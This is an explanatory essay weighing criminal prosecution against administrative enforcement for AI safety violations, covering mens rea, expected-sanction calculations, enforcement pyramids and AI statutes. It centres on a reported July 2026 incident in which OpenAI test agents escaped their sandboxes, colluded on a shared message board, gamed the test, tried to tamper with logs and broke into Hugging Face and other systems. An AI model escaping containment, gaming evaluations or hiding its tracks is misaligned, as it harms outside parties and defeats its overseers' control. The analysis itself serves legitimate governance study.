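# When AI safety violations should be prosecuted as crimes and when they should be handled by regulators

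## Criminal and administrative enforcement, and the kinds of AI misconduct at issue

AI safety rules set out what developers must do to keep their AI systems from causing serious harm. A rule may require a company to test a model before releasing it, report an accident to a public authority, or keep a dangerous experiment cut off from the internet. The strictest rules generally apply to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. When a developer breaks a rule, a regulator can fine the company or order it to change its practices, which is called administrative enforcement. Or a prosecutor can charge the company, its managers or both with a crime.

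Where the line between the two should fall is an old question in pollution control and workplace safety, and there are three main answers to it for AI. One is that regulators should start with fines and orders and seldom go further. Another is that a dangerous safety failure should be a crime in itself. The third keeps prosecution for companies that lie to the authorities, hide what happened or defy an order. The question became a practical one in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. (An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out long tasks with little human direction.)

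### One violation, two routes

In a hypothetical case, a law requires frontier developers to isolate their hacking tests from the internet. One developer leaves a connection open for a month, and during that time an AI agent gets out and damages another firm's records.

Criminal and administrative enforcement both begin when someone discovers the misconduct. The regulator may learn of the open connection from an inspection, an employee or the damaged firm. The developer may also report it voluntarily, which lawyers call self-reporting.

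In administrative enforcement, the regulator does nearly everything. Its staff demand documents and question employees, usually without asking a judge first. Its officials decide whether the developer broke the rule, and they typically need to find only that this is more likely than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence in the United States and the balance of probabilities in England. The developer can argue its side, sometimes before an administrative judge inside the agency, and can appeal to an ordinary court afterwards. If the developer loses, the regulator can fine it, order it to seal its tests, or suspend its licence where the activity needs one. The company pays any fine, so its shareholders ultimately bear the cost.

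Many agencies cannot impose fines. They or a state's attorney general (its chief legal officer) must instead ask a court to order a civil penalty. They normally still have to show only that a violation is more likely than not, and the defendant does not get a criminal conviction. In the United States, the Supreme Court moved more cases into court in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), when it held that a defendant facing civil penalties for securities fraud has a right to a jury. Civil penalties are similar enough to a regulator's own fines to count as administrative enforcement here, except where the difference matters. Individuals can also be defendants. In June 2026, Florida sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over alleged harms from the chatbot ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).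 The state wants up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026).

A criminal case begins when the regulator refers it to prosecutors, or when the police and prosecutors open one on their own. The prosecutor decides whether to charge anyone and may decline because the evidence is weak or the office is short of staff. For a serious federal crime in the United States, a grand jury (a panel of citizens) must also find probable cause. At trial the prosecutor must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. For most offences those elements include what somebody at the developer knew or intended about the open connection, and an employee under suspicion can refuse to answer questions about it. Many corporate cases end before trial in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge and later drop it if the company meets agreed terms, such as paying a sum and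 reforming its controls.

Courts convict companies every year of manslaughter, bribery, environmental crimes and other offences. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, makes this point in arguing for a new AI offence. He adds that a conviction can support an order to withdraw a model, or a period of probation during which the company must build a compliance programme under supervision. A regulator with a well-drafted statute could issue much the same orders, but only a criminal court can impose prison as a punishment, and only on individuals. A conviction also condemns the conduct publicly in a way that a fine does not, which is Slabe's main reason for wanting the offence.

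The state can use both administrative and criminal enforcement. In the hypothetical case, the regulator could order the developer to seal its tests within the week, then refer the matter to prosecutors a year later, after reading the internal messages.

### States of mind

Lawyers call the state of mind an offence requires its *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, ranks four levels of *mens rea*. The open connection can illustrate all four.

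Intent, which the Code calls purpose, is the most culpable mental state. An engineer has it if he opens the connection because he wants the agent to get out. Knowledge comes next. A manager acts knowingly if he runs a test without wanting an escape but is practically certain that one will follow. He is reckless if he sees a substantial and unjustifiable risk of escape and goes ahead anyway. He is negligent if he doesn't see such a risk but a reasonable person in the same job would have. Criminal negligence usually requires more than an ordinary slip, with conduct that falls far below what a careful person would do.

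Strict liability sits below all four because the state of mind is irrelevant and the open connection is enough. Most administrative penalties work roughly like this, although regulators often consider fault when setting the amount. Strict liability is much rarer in criminal law. Slabe notes that the US Supreme Court has largely confined it to public welfare offences and regulatory crimes with modest penalties. The Court has also come close to strict liability for individuals. In *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975), it upheld convictions of senior officers for what their employees had done. The prosecution did not have to show that the officers had performed the act or known of it, though an officer who could show he was powerless to prevent the violation had a defence.

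The level of fault a law requires determines what investigators have to find. For strict liability, they need the network records. For negligence, they also need an expert on what competent developers do. For recklessness or knowledge, they need evidence of what particular people understood at the time, such as a warning that a manager read and disregarded.

### The expected sanction

Whether a sanction deters depends on the odds of facing it as well as on its size. The usual way to combine them, which the economist Gary Becker made standard in 1968, is the expected sanction:

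ES = p × S

Here p is the probability that the authorities catch and sanction a violator, and S is the size of the sanction. A company that cares only about money will break a rule whenever the gain from doing so exceeds ES.

A fine can be much larger than the gain from a violation and still fail to deter it. In a hypothetical case, a developer can save $10 million by skipping a round of safety tests, and the fine for skipping them is $50 million. If the regulator catches and fines only one violator in 20, the expected fine is 0.05 × $50 million, or $2.5 million, so the developer comes out $7.5 million ahead on average. To remove that gain, the state would have to raise the fine to $200 million or catch and fine one violator in five.

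Switching to prosecution does not automatically raise the expected sanction. Suppose the regulator still detects one violation in 20, prosecutors take up one in five of those, and they win four cases in five. Then p falls to 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.008, and the criminal fine would have to be $312.5 million to match the $2.5 million expected sanction of the administrative route. The case for prosecution therefore rests on a much larger S, or on consequences that the company cannot simply pay for. A manager may fear even a small chance of prison far more than shareholders fear a fine. The formula also assumes that companies know p and act on it, and many may not.

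### Six kinds of misconduct

"Breaking an AI safety rule" covers conduct as different as a late form and a lie to an investigator. Six kinds are worth separating:

1. **Paperwork and deadline failures.** A developer files a required safety report three weeks late or leaves out a section. No bad motive is necessary, and usually nobody is in danger as a direct result.
2. **Careless safety failures.** The developer takes less care than a competent developer would, without anyone there grasping how serious the danger is. This is the territory of negligence.
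3. **Knowingly running or releasing a system despite a serious known danger.** Somebody with authority understands the danger and goes ahead. The state of mind is knowledge or recklessness, and harm need not follow.
4. **False or withheld safety information.** The developer misstates test results to a regulator or the public, or keeps back information that it has a duty to disclose.
5. **Destroying evidence or punishing whistleblowers.** Staff delete logs after an investigation starts, say, or the company dismisses an employee for lawfully reporting a danger.
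6. **Operating without a required authorisation or against a stop order.** The developer trains or runs a model for which it needed a licence, or carries on after a regulator or court has told it to stop.

A single episode can involve several of these kinds of misconduct. If the hypothetical developer never noticed its open connection, it was careless. If a manager read a warning about the connection and let the test continue, the failure was knowing. If the company then told the regulator that nothing had escaped, it gave false safety information, whatever the cause of the original lapse. Some kinds also require more technical judgement than others. A court must settle how much care is enough before it can decide whether a developer was careless, and that standard is still forming for AI agents, whereas it mostly needs the order and the dates to decide whether the developer defied an order.

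### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing agents' hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards reduced. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it off the open internet. Agents escaped, reached part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. By Slabe's account, they also hacked at least one other company, all as part of an effort to cheat on the test and cover their tracks. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's summary of the state's case in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications.

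The best evidence on scale comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where marked. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned shared message board between 7 and 13 July, although each was supposed to be working in a separate sandbox. Within four hours, agents had developed a general way of cheating on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the results, including by trying to tamper with logs. About 700 agents took part in the attack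 on Hugging Face. Six days is a short time to investigate an incident of this size, and the investigators were studying how the agents behaved, not what OpenAI's managers knew.

OpenAI says it learned of its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face only days later, when Hugging Face told it (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). It announced the incident on 21 July and published a longer account on 26 August. More cases came to light in the following weeks, including unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by 30 September OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about "misaligned activity" by its models. Slabe reports that Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and found three intrusions it had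 missed, from environments that had not been sealed "due to a misunderstanding", and that Meta made a similar disclosure in August.

### The official response

Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. State officials were the first to act. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced that 15 states were demanding an explanation from OpenAI (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) reported that the states also told Altman to preserve the company's records. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Slabe describes the subpoena as resting on consumer-protection law. On 2 November,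 *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware's justice department, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, had served its own subpoena.

At the federal level, Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that Hawley called it reckless that testing had continued after the agents' behaviour was detected. A Senate inquiry can uncover evidence but cannot fine anyone. Duball also relayed press reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, was investigating OpenAI and other developers. The White House responded with a nonbinding framework under which OpenAI and others promised more internal oversight and independent audits.

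California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month, as his office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI responded with mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. On 16 November he filed a civil suit against the company and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, an old ground for stopping conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. Bonta wants court orders to stop the practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

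The total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size even with p at 100 percent. A court could reach a far larger sum by counting differently, for example by the number of users misled. Unless it does, only the court orders and the surrender of profits could hurt OpenAI.

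OpenAI rejects the premise of California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

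No prosecutor had publicly announced a criminal investigation into the break-in by early December 2026. The FBI declined to comment two days after OpenAI's first announcement (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*), which is not evidence either way, since criminal investigations often stay secret until charges are filed. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that Florida has widened an investigation of OpenAI to consider possible criminal charges. But that investigation began before the break-in, and an earlier report, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (Rohrer, 2026), describes its subject as an OpenAI chat platform.

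The closest thing to a criminal accusation so far is a civil lawsuit. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer crime statute, which is part of the state's penal code. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the group alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to do so. It also invokes a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Slabe thinks no existing criminal offence squarely fits what happened.

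### Which kinds of misconduct the facts could fit

The OpenAI incident most easily fits the category of a careless safety failure. OpenAI ran agents with strong hacking abilities in sandboxes that did not hold, and it learned of the attack from the victim. A court would still have to decide whether a competent developer would have done better in July 2026. Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta suggest that the whole industry fell short. OpenAI can cite them as evidence that it met the normal standard, while its critics can argue that they show the standard was too low.

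Several accusers go further and allege that OpenAI knew of the danger. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that the company was "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The nonprofit similarly claims that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The public facts do not yet settle these allegations. If someone senior knew before the attack that agents were escaping and let the tests continue, the case moves from carelessness to knowingly running a dangerous system. OpenAI has the messages and alerts that would show whether this happened.

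California also accuses OpenAI of misstating or withholding safety information. Bonta calls its safety promises deceptive and contrasts the 80-odd incidents it admitted to investigators with the 27 it had disclosed publicly. Not disclosing an incident is misconduct only if the company had a duty to disclose it or if the omission made another statement misleading. It is also unclear whether there were any paperwork or deadline failures, because it is doubtful that any state AI statute required a report of the break-in.

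The evidence that OpenAI destroyed records or punished whistleblowers is weaker still. The 15 states' demand that OpenAI preserve its records was a precaution and doesn't imply they had found that anyone deleted them. The agents' attempts to tamper with logs would count only if someone at OpenAI directed or exploited them. Duball, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, noted that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them confirmed having been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research during the review of the incident. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and broke its policies. It is harder to judge whether the firings were retaliation, because that depends on what the employees shared and whether any whistleblower law protected them when they shared it.

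Nobody has publicly alleged that OpenAI ran the July tests without a required authorisation or against a stop order. But California is asking for binding court orders, and if a judge grants them and OpenAI violates them, the court could hold the company in criminal contempt.

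## The case for fines and orders first

Most defenders of this position would keep criminal penalties for companies but try fines and orders first. They argue that a fine or an order costs less than a trial, reaches more violators sooner, and preserves the company's working relationship with the regulator. On this view, prosecution makes sense only when fines and orders have failed, or when the conduct is so grave that no fine would be an adequate response.

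### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known version of the argument comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They pictured a regulator's sanctions as a pyramid, with mild measures at the broad base, where most cases end, and drastic ones at the narrow tip. The regulator starts at the bottom and climbs only if the company does not cooperate. For the developer that left its hacking test connected to the internet, the climb would go like this:

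1. **Persuasion.** Inspectors explain the danger and ask the developer to close the connection. Most companies do so.
2. **Warning.** If the connection stays open, the regulator sends a formal letter that names the rule, sets a deadline and spells out what will follow.
3. **Fine.** The deadline passes and the regulator imposes a penalty, or asks a court for one.
4. **Prosecution.** The developer pays and carries on as before, so the regulator refers the company and the responsible managers to prosecutors.
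5. **Loss of licence.** The regulator suspends and finally revokes the developer's permission to operate. This can end the business, which is why it sits above prosecution.

The threat of each step gives the company a reason to comply at the one below. Suppose that sealing the test properly would cost the developer $2 million and that the fine for refusing is $5 million. A developer that refuses and is then fined pays $7 million, because it still has to seal the test. If the regulator escalates with probability q, refusing costs q × $7 million on average, so complying is cheaper when q is above 2/7, or about 29 percent. With a fine of only $1 million, q has to be above 2/3. A regulator with weak penalties has to follow through far more often to get the same cooperation.

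Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to use the harshest penalties, those at the top of the enforcement pyramid, only rarely. Some managers obey the law because they think they should, others only when it is in their interest, and a regulator usually cannot tell them apart in advance. If it opens with a prosecution, the willing ones call their lawyers and stop volunteering information. If it never goes beyond persuasion, the calculating ones exploit it. A regulator can find out which are which with little harm by starting gently and escalating if a company does not comply. Ayres and Braithwaite called a regulator with severe powers in reserve a "benign big gun". It must sometimes use those powers, because companies will eventually discount a threat that no regulator ever carries out.

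The pyramid works best where the regulator and the company deal with each other repeatedly and have time between steps. That is a weakness for AI, where incidents can happen quickly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed about two and a half days, less time than a typical warning letter gives a company to respond. Braithwaite has since described starting at the bottom as a presumption that a regulator can set aside when the danger is grave. A regulator therefore need not begin with warning letters while an agent is loose, but the pyramid offers little guidance on which dangers justify skipping steps.

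### When criminal law is worth its cost

Economists reach a similar conclusion by considering the cost of a trial. Faure and Svatikova (2012), in *Criminal or administrative law to protect the environment?*, bring together criteria from Anthony Ogus, and later Roger Bowles, Michael Faure and Nuno Garoupa, for when the extra expense of criminal law is justified. Criminal law is the better tool when the harm to society or the offender's gain is large, when violations are hard to detect, and when a conviction adds stigma or teaches the public that the conduct is wrong. Detection matters because the expected sanction is the probability of punishment times its severity (ES = p × S). If that probability is tiny, a fine large enough to deter violations may exceed what the company owns, whereas prison doesn't depend on the offender's wealth.

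Administrative enforcement is preferable when the harm is small enough for the violator to pay for it, when licensing and monitoring prevent harm better than punishment afterwards, or when the violator did not know what the rule required. In the last case, explaining the rule may do more good than any sanction.

A safety report that arrives three weeks late meets every test for administrative treatment. The harm is slight, the developer can afford the fine, and the regulator is almost certain to notice the missed deadline, so a fine only a little larger than the gain from delay is enough to deter it. A conviction would add stigma that the conduct hardly deserves. The answer would change if the developer had delayed in order to hide something, because the wrong would then be concealment.

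Careless safety failures are harder to assign to either criminal law or regulation. The possible harm is very large and detection is unreliable, and both facts favour criminal law. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack from the victim, and Anthropic found three intrusions only when it reviewed old test runs. But competent developers still disagree about how to isolate an AI agent adequately, so some failures will reflect poor information more than indifference. Inspection can also prevent harm, because an inspector who finds the open connection in its first week can have it closed before anything escapes.

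In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a main task of early rules for frontier developers is to gather evidence, because the nature of the dangerous properties, and how to measure them, is still "murky and contested". They were not writing about sanctions, but if the experts who write the rules are still learning how to recognize danger, it is hard to say that a manager who missed it deserves a criminal record. This argument is much weaker when the manager did see the danger.

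Faure and Svatikova base their argument on a regulator with a fixed budget. Prosecutors with limited staff pick the cases that seem most important to them, and the rest often end without a sanction. Faure and Svatikova's figures from four European jurisdictions tend to confirm this. Suppose there are 40 similar violations and $2 million to spend on them. A prosecution costs $500,000 and ends in a $5 million fine, while an administrative case costs $50,000 and ends in a $1 million fine. The budget would cover four prosecutions, yielding $20 million in fines, or administrative cases for all 40 violations, yielding $40 million.

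- If the state only prosecutes, it can afford four cases. A violator's chance of punishment is 10 percent and the expected sanction is $500,000.
- If it spends half the money on each route, it can afford two prosecutions and 20 administrative fines. The expected sanction is 0.05 × $5 million + 0.5 × $1 million, or $750,000.

The mixed strategy deters more even though each administrative fine is only a fifth of the criminal one. This stops being true if the administrative fine falls below $500,000, because a dollar spent on prosecution then buys more punishment. Faure and Svatikova concede that administrative sanctions may in practice be too low to deter. They also want administrative fines to supplement criminal law, not replace it, partly because of prison and stigma, which this calculation leaves out.

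Many companies comply even where sanctions are rare and mild, a finding that economists call the Harrington paradox. It gives the enforcement pyramid some support, since it suggests that persuasion and the wish to stay on good terms with a regulator help bring about compliance. But the finding comes from industries with long experience of inspection, and frontier developers have hardly any.

### The Macrory review and the American order of 2025

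For decades, British regulators had few powers to fine, so the formal sanction for most regulatory breaches was criminal prosecution. Richard Macrory, a law professor who reviewed the system for the government, concluded in his 2006 final report that regulators relied too heavily on the courts. Prosecution was slow and expensive, the fines were often smaller than the money the company had saved by breaking the rule, and many breaches went unpunished because they did not seem to merit a trial. Macrory recommended that regulators impose fines themselves, with appeals to a tribunal, that every sanction aim to remove the gain from the breach, and that prosecution be kept for serious cases.

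Parliament adopted much of this in the Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008. Before imposing one of the new fines, a regulator must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that the company committed the offence, which is a stricter test than most administrative systems use. The reform moved the decision from the courts to regulators but kept the criminal standard of proof, so it gives up part of the saving that economists expect from administrative enforcement.

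In the United States the push came from worry about unfairness to defendants. Federal agencies have written so many rules with criminal penalties attached that nobody has a reliable count. On 9 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, which made it federal policy to disfavour criminal enforcement of such rules. The order describes prosecution as most appropriate for people who know what a regulation requires and wilfully break it, causing or risking substantial public harm. It also told agencies to list their criminal regulations and to publish guidance on when they would refer a violation to the Justice Department. Agencies including the Department of Labor then adopted the factors the order had set out:

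- the harm or risk of harm from the violation;
- the defendant's potential gain;
- whether the defendant had specialised knowledge or held a licence in the industry;
- any evidence that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, or knew of the regulation.

These factors protect a small business that accidentally breaks an obscure rule, but they protect a frontier developer much less. Its staff are among the world's few experts on the danger, skipping a test can save it millions, and its lawyers probably followed the rule through every draft. Only the last factor, awareness, is in doubt, and in a case of pure carelessness it would usually count against a referral. The order binds only federal agencies, and most American AI safety law so far comes from the states.

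### What AI safety statutes provide

Legislators writing AI safety laws have mostly chosen fines and orders. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to publish a report on each new frontier model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers and bars materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York's legislature amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to SB 53. The act imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

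The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models more broadly. Their providers must document each model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If a model poses what the act calls systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The European Commission can fine a provider that breaks these duties intentionally or negligently, so this is not strict liability. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

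Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in July. The bill would require large developers to write and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and has not become law.

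| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Who enforces it | Maximum money penalty | Crime created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | State attorney general, in court | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | State attorney general, in court | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | European Commission | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |
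| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill in committee; Representative Lori Trahan issued a revision in November | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general, in court | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for breaching a suspension order | Wilful breach of a suspension order: up to $1 million and 10 years in prison |

Fining by the day can greatly increase the maximum penalty. A developer that files an incident report three weeks late would face up to $21 million under the FRONTIER Act's July text, but at most $1 million under SB 53 if a court treated the delay as one violation.

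The July text comes closest of the four to a pyramid. Before suspending a model, the Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A provisional suspension would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. Violating the order would incur the daily penalty, but would be a crime only if the violation was wilful. Even a knowingly false statement in a required safety report would carry at most a civil penalty.

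The American laws, though, lack the middle step in Ayres and Braithwaite's design, a fine that the regulator can impose itself. Only the European Commission has that power. In California, New York and the July text of the federal bill, an attorney general has to sue, so the savings that Faure and Svatikova expect from informal proceedings largely disappear. *Jarkesy* gives Congress a reason to send penalties through the courts, but doing so leaves the officials who receive the incident reports unable to fine anyone.

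Federal proposals are still changing. The July text of a bill led by Representatives Lori Trahan and Obernolte aimed to displace closely related state laws, and named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Trahan released a revised version in November without Obernolte, and *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that it would set a federal floor. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills and noted that none would override stronger state laws. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. That would give regulators the top step of the pyramid, which existing American law lacks.

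### When a fine becomes a price

A company can treat a capped fine as a cost of doing business. SB 53 caps the fine for a single violation at $1 million, so a developer that saves $10 million by skipping a round of tests comes out $9 million ahead, even if the attorney general catches it every time.

Defenders of fines reply that legislators can raise the cap. The EU's 3 percent rule would allow a fine of $1.5 billion against a company with $50 billion in turnover. If the Commission caught only one violator in 20 but fined it the maximum, the expected fine would still be $75 million, well above the $10 million saving. Britain dropped its £250,000 cap on the Environment Agency's variable penalties in 2023. Legislators could also link fines to profit, as South Korea has sought to do for workplace deaths. For AI developers, turnover or the sum the violation saved is a better base, because a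 company that is losing money while it grows may have no profit.

California considered a different formula before it settled on SB 53. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) describes a bill that would have set civil penalties at up to 10 percent of the cost of training the model, excluding labour, and up to 30 percent for repeat violations. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum would have been $100 million, then $300 million. The governor vetoed the final bill in September 2024. Weil, a law professor who favours making developers pay for all the harm their models cause, objected that training cost, though easy to measure, may be only weakly related to the danger.

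Weil's more serious point is that a developer cannot lose more money than it has, which limits every money sanction. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer weighs an expected loss of only $200 million because it can lose at most $20 billion. A larger fine after a disaster would not add deterrence, because the company would already be bankrupt. Weil proposes heavy damages for near misses and mandatory insurance, so that the developer pays for the risk while it still has money. Penalties for unsafe testing that has not yet harmed anyone follow the same logic.

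Suspending a model also avoids the problem, because it can stop the danger before the damage occurs. It can also cost a developer far more than a fine. A developer that earns $20 million a day from a model loses $140 million in a week's suspension, and no statutory cap limits that loss. OpenAI voluntarily stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, which shows that a pause is at least practicable. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida is asking a court to bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

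If hospitals and banks depend on a model, a developer may bet that the regulator will never suspend it, because their complaints would arrive within hours. The FRONTIER Act's July text would also allow suspension only if the Secretary found a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face break-in caused no harm on that scale, so to order a suspension in July, the Secretary would have had to show that the next escape might. For an ordinary careless failure, the developer would still face a civil penalty.

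### Captured regulators and outside auditors

Regulators can also grow too close to the companies they oversee, which economists call capture. Faure and Svatikova list it among the risks of leaving enforcement to an agency. Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to use persuasion most, but it happens in private meetings where an outsider can't easily tell patience from collusion. AI regulators are especially vulnerable to capture. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to the government's lack of technical expertise in AI, and an agency that relies on developers to explain their own models will tend to see the risks as the developers do.

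To make it harder for companies to win over their regulator, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the right to bring cases themselves. The FRONTIER Act's July text would give state attorneys general a similar role. They could sign up to receive incident reports and could sue if the federal government did not, so a developer would have to win over many enforcers instead of one.

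Lawmakers have placed more hope in outside auditors. In September 2026 California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Lau and colleagues report that these laws create state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. AI companies also promised external audits in the voluntary accord they signed with the White House that month, and Hashim and colleagues report that officials have given developers until 31 December to hire the auditors.

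An auditor paid by the company it audits can be captured too. To prevent this, the July text would bar the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other and forbid payment that depends on the result. The largest developers would also need a licensed verification organisation with access to unredacted records. It would report to the government at least every six months, and within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies.

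Licensed verifiers would face little legal risk if they missed a danger. The House bill's July text protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. A verifier that was merely lax could lose its licence, and that decision would rest with the same regulator whose independence the verifiers are there to protect.

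## The case for making dangerous safety failures a crime

Supporters of a new criminal offense usually want prosecutors to handle failures that endanger lives or threaten systems many people depend on, and regulators to handle late reports and minor lapses. They argue that a fine can't take more than the company owns, and that the shareholders pay it, so the managers who took the risk may lose nothing. Damages compensate the victim without establishing that anyone did wrong. A criminal court can publicly condemn the company and imprison the people who made the decision.

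### The limits of fines and damages

In *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"* (1981), the law professor John Coffee used the term "deterrence trap" for cases where the fine needed to cancel a company's expected gain from breaking the law is larger than everything the company owns. In his example, a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million by breaking the law and has an 8 percent chance of getting caught. The fine would have to be $1 million ÷ 0.08, or $12.5 million, which the company doesn't have. An AI start-up worth $2 billion that can gain $100 million by skipping its containment tests is in the same trap if its chance of being punished is below 5 percent. A company as rich as Google is rarely in this trap, since legislators could set a fine high enough to deter it.

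Limited assets can also lead a company to spend too little on safety, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose the $20 billion developer with a 1 percent risk of causing $500 billion in damage could halve that risk by spending $300 million on containment. The improvement would save society $2.5 billion on average but the developer only $100 million, so the developer would not pay for it.

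Shavell had argued a year earlier that prison is worth its high cost to society only where monetary sanctions deter too little. But he also considered limited assets a reason to regulate safety before harm occurs, so his reasoning supports inspections and licences at least as much as it supports a new crime.

Prosecution has a clearer advantage in reaching managers. A manager who earns a $3 million bonus by launching on time can keep it even if the company is fined two years later, and may have left by then. Coffee proposed an "equity fine", under which a convicted company would issue new shares to a fund for crime victims. That would suit a developer with a high valuation and little cash, and it would hurt managers who hold shares, but it could not take more than the company is worth. Regulators can sometimes fine managers personally or ban them from running companies, but an employer or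 insurer may reimburse a fine. Managers have to serve a prison sentence themselves. South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act exposes executives to prison over workplace deaths.

Prison sentences are limited too, and a manager may discount one that depends on an unlikely disaster. Suppose a lapse has a 1 percent chance of causing harm, and prosecutors convict the manager in half the cases where harm occurs. With a five-year sentence, the expected punishment is about nine days. Now suppose creating the danger is itself a crime. If investigators discover one in five dangerous lapses, prosecutors convict the manager in half of those cases, and the sentence is two years, the expected punishment is 73 days.

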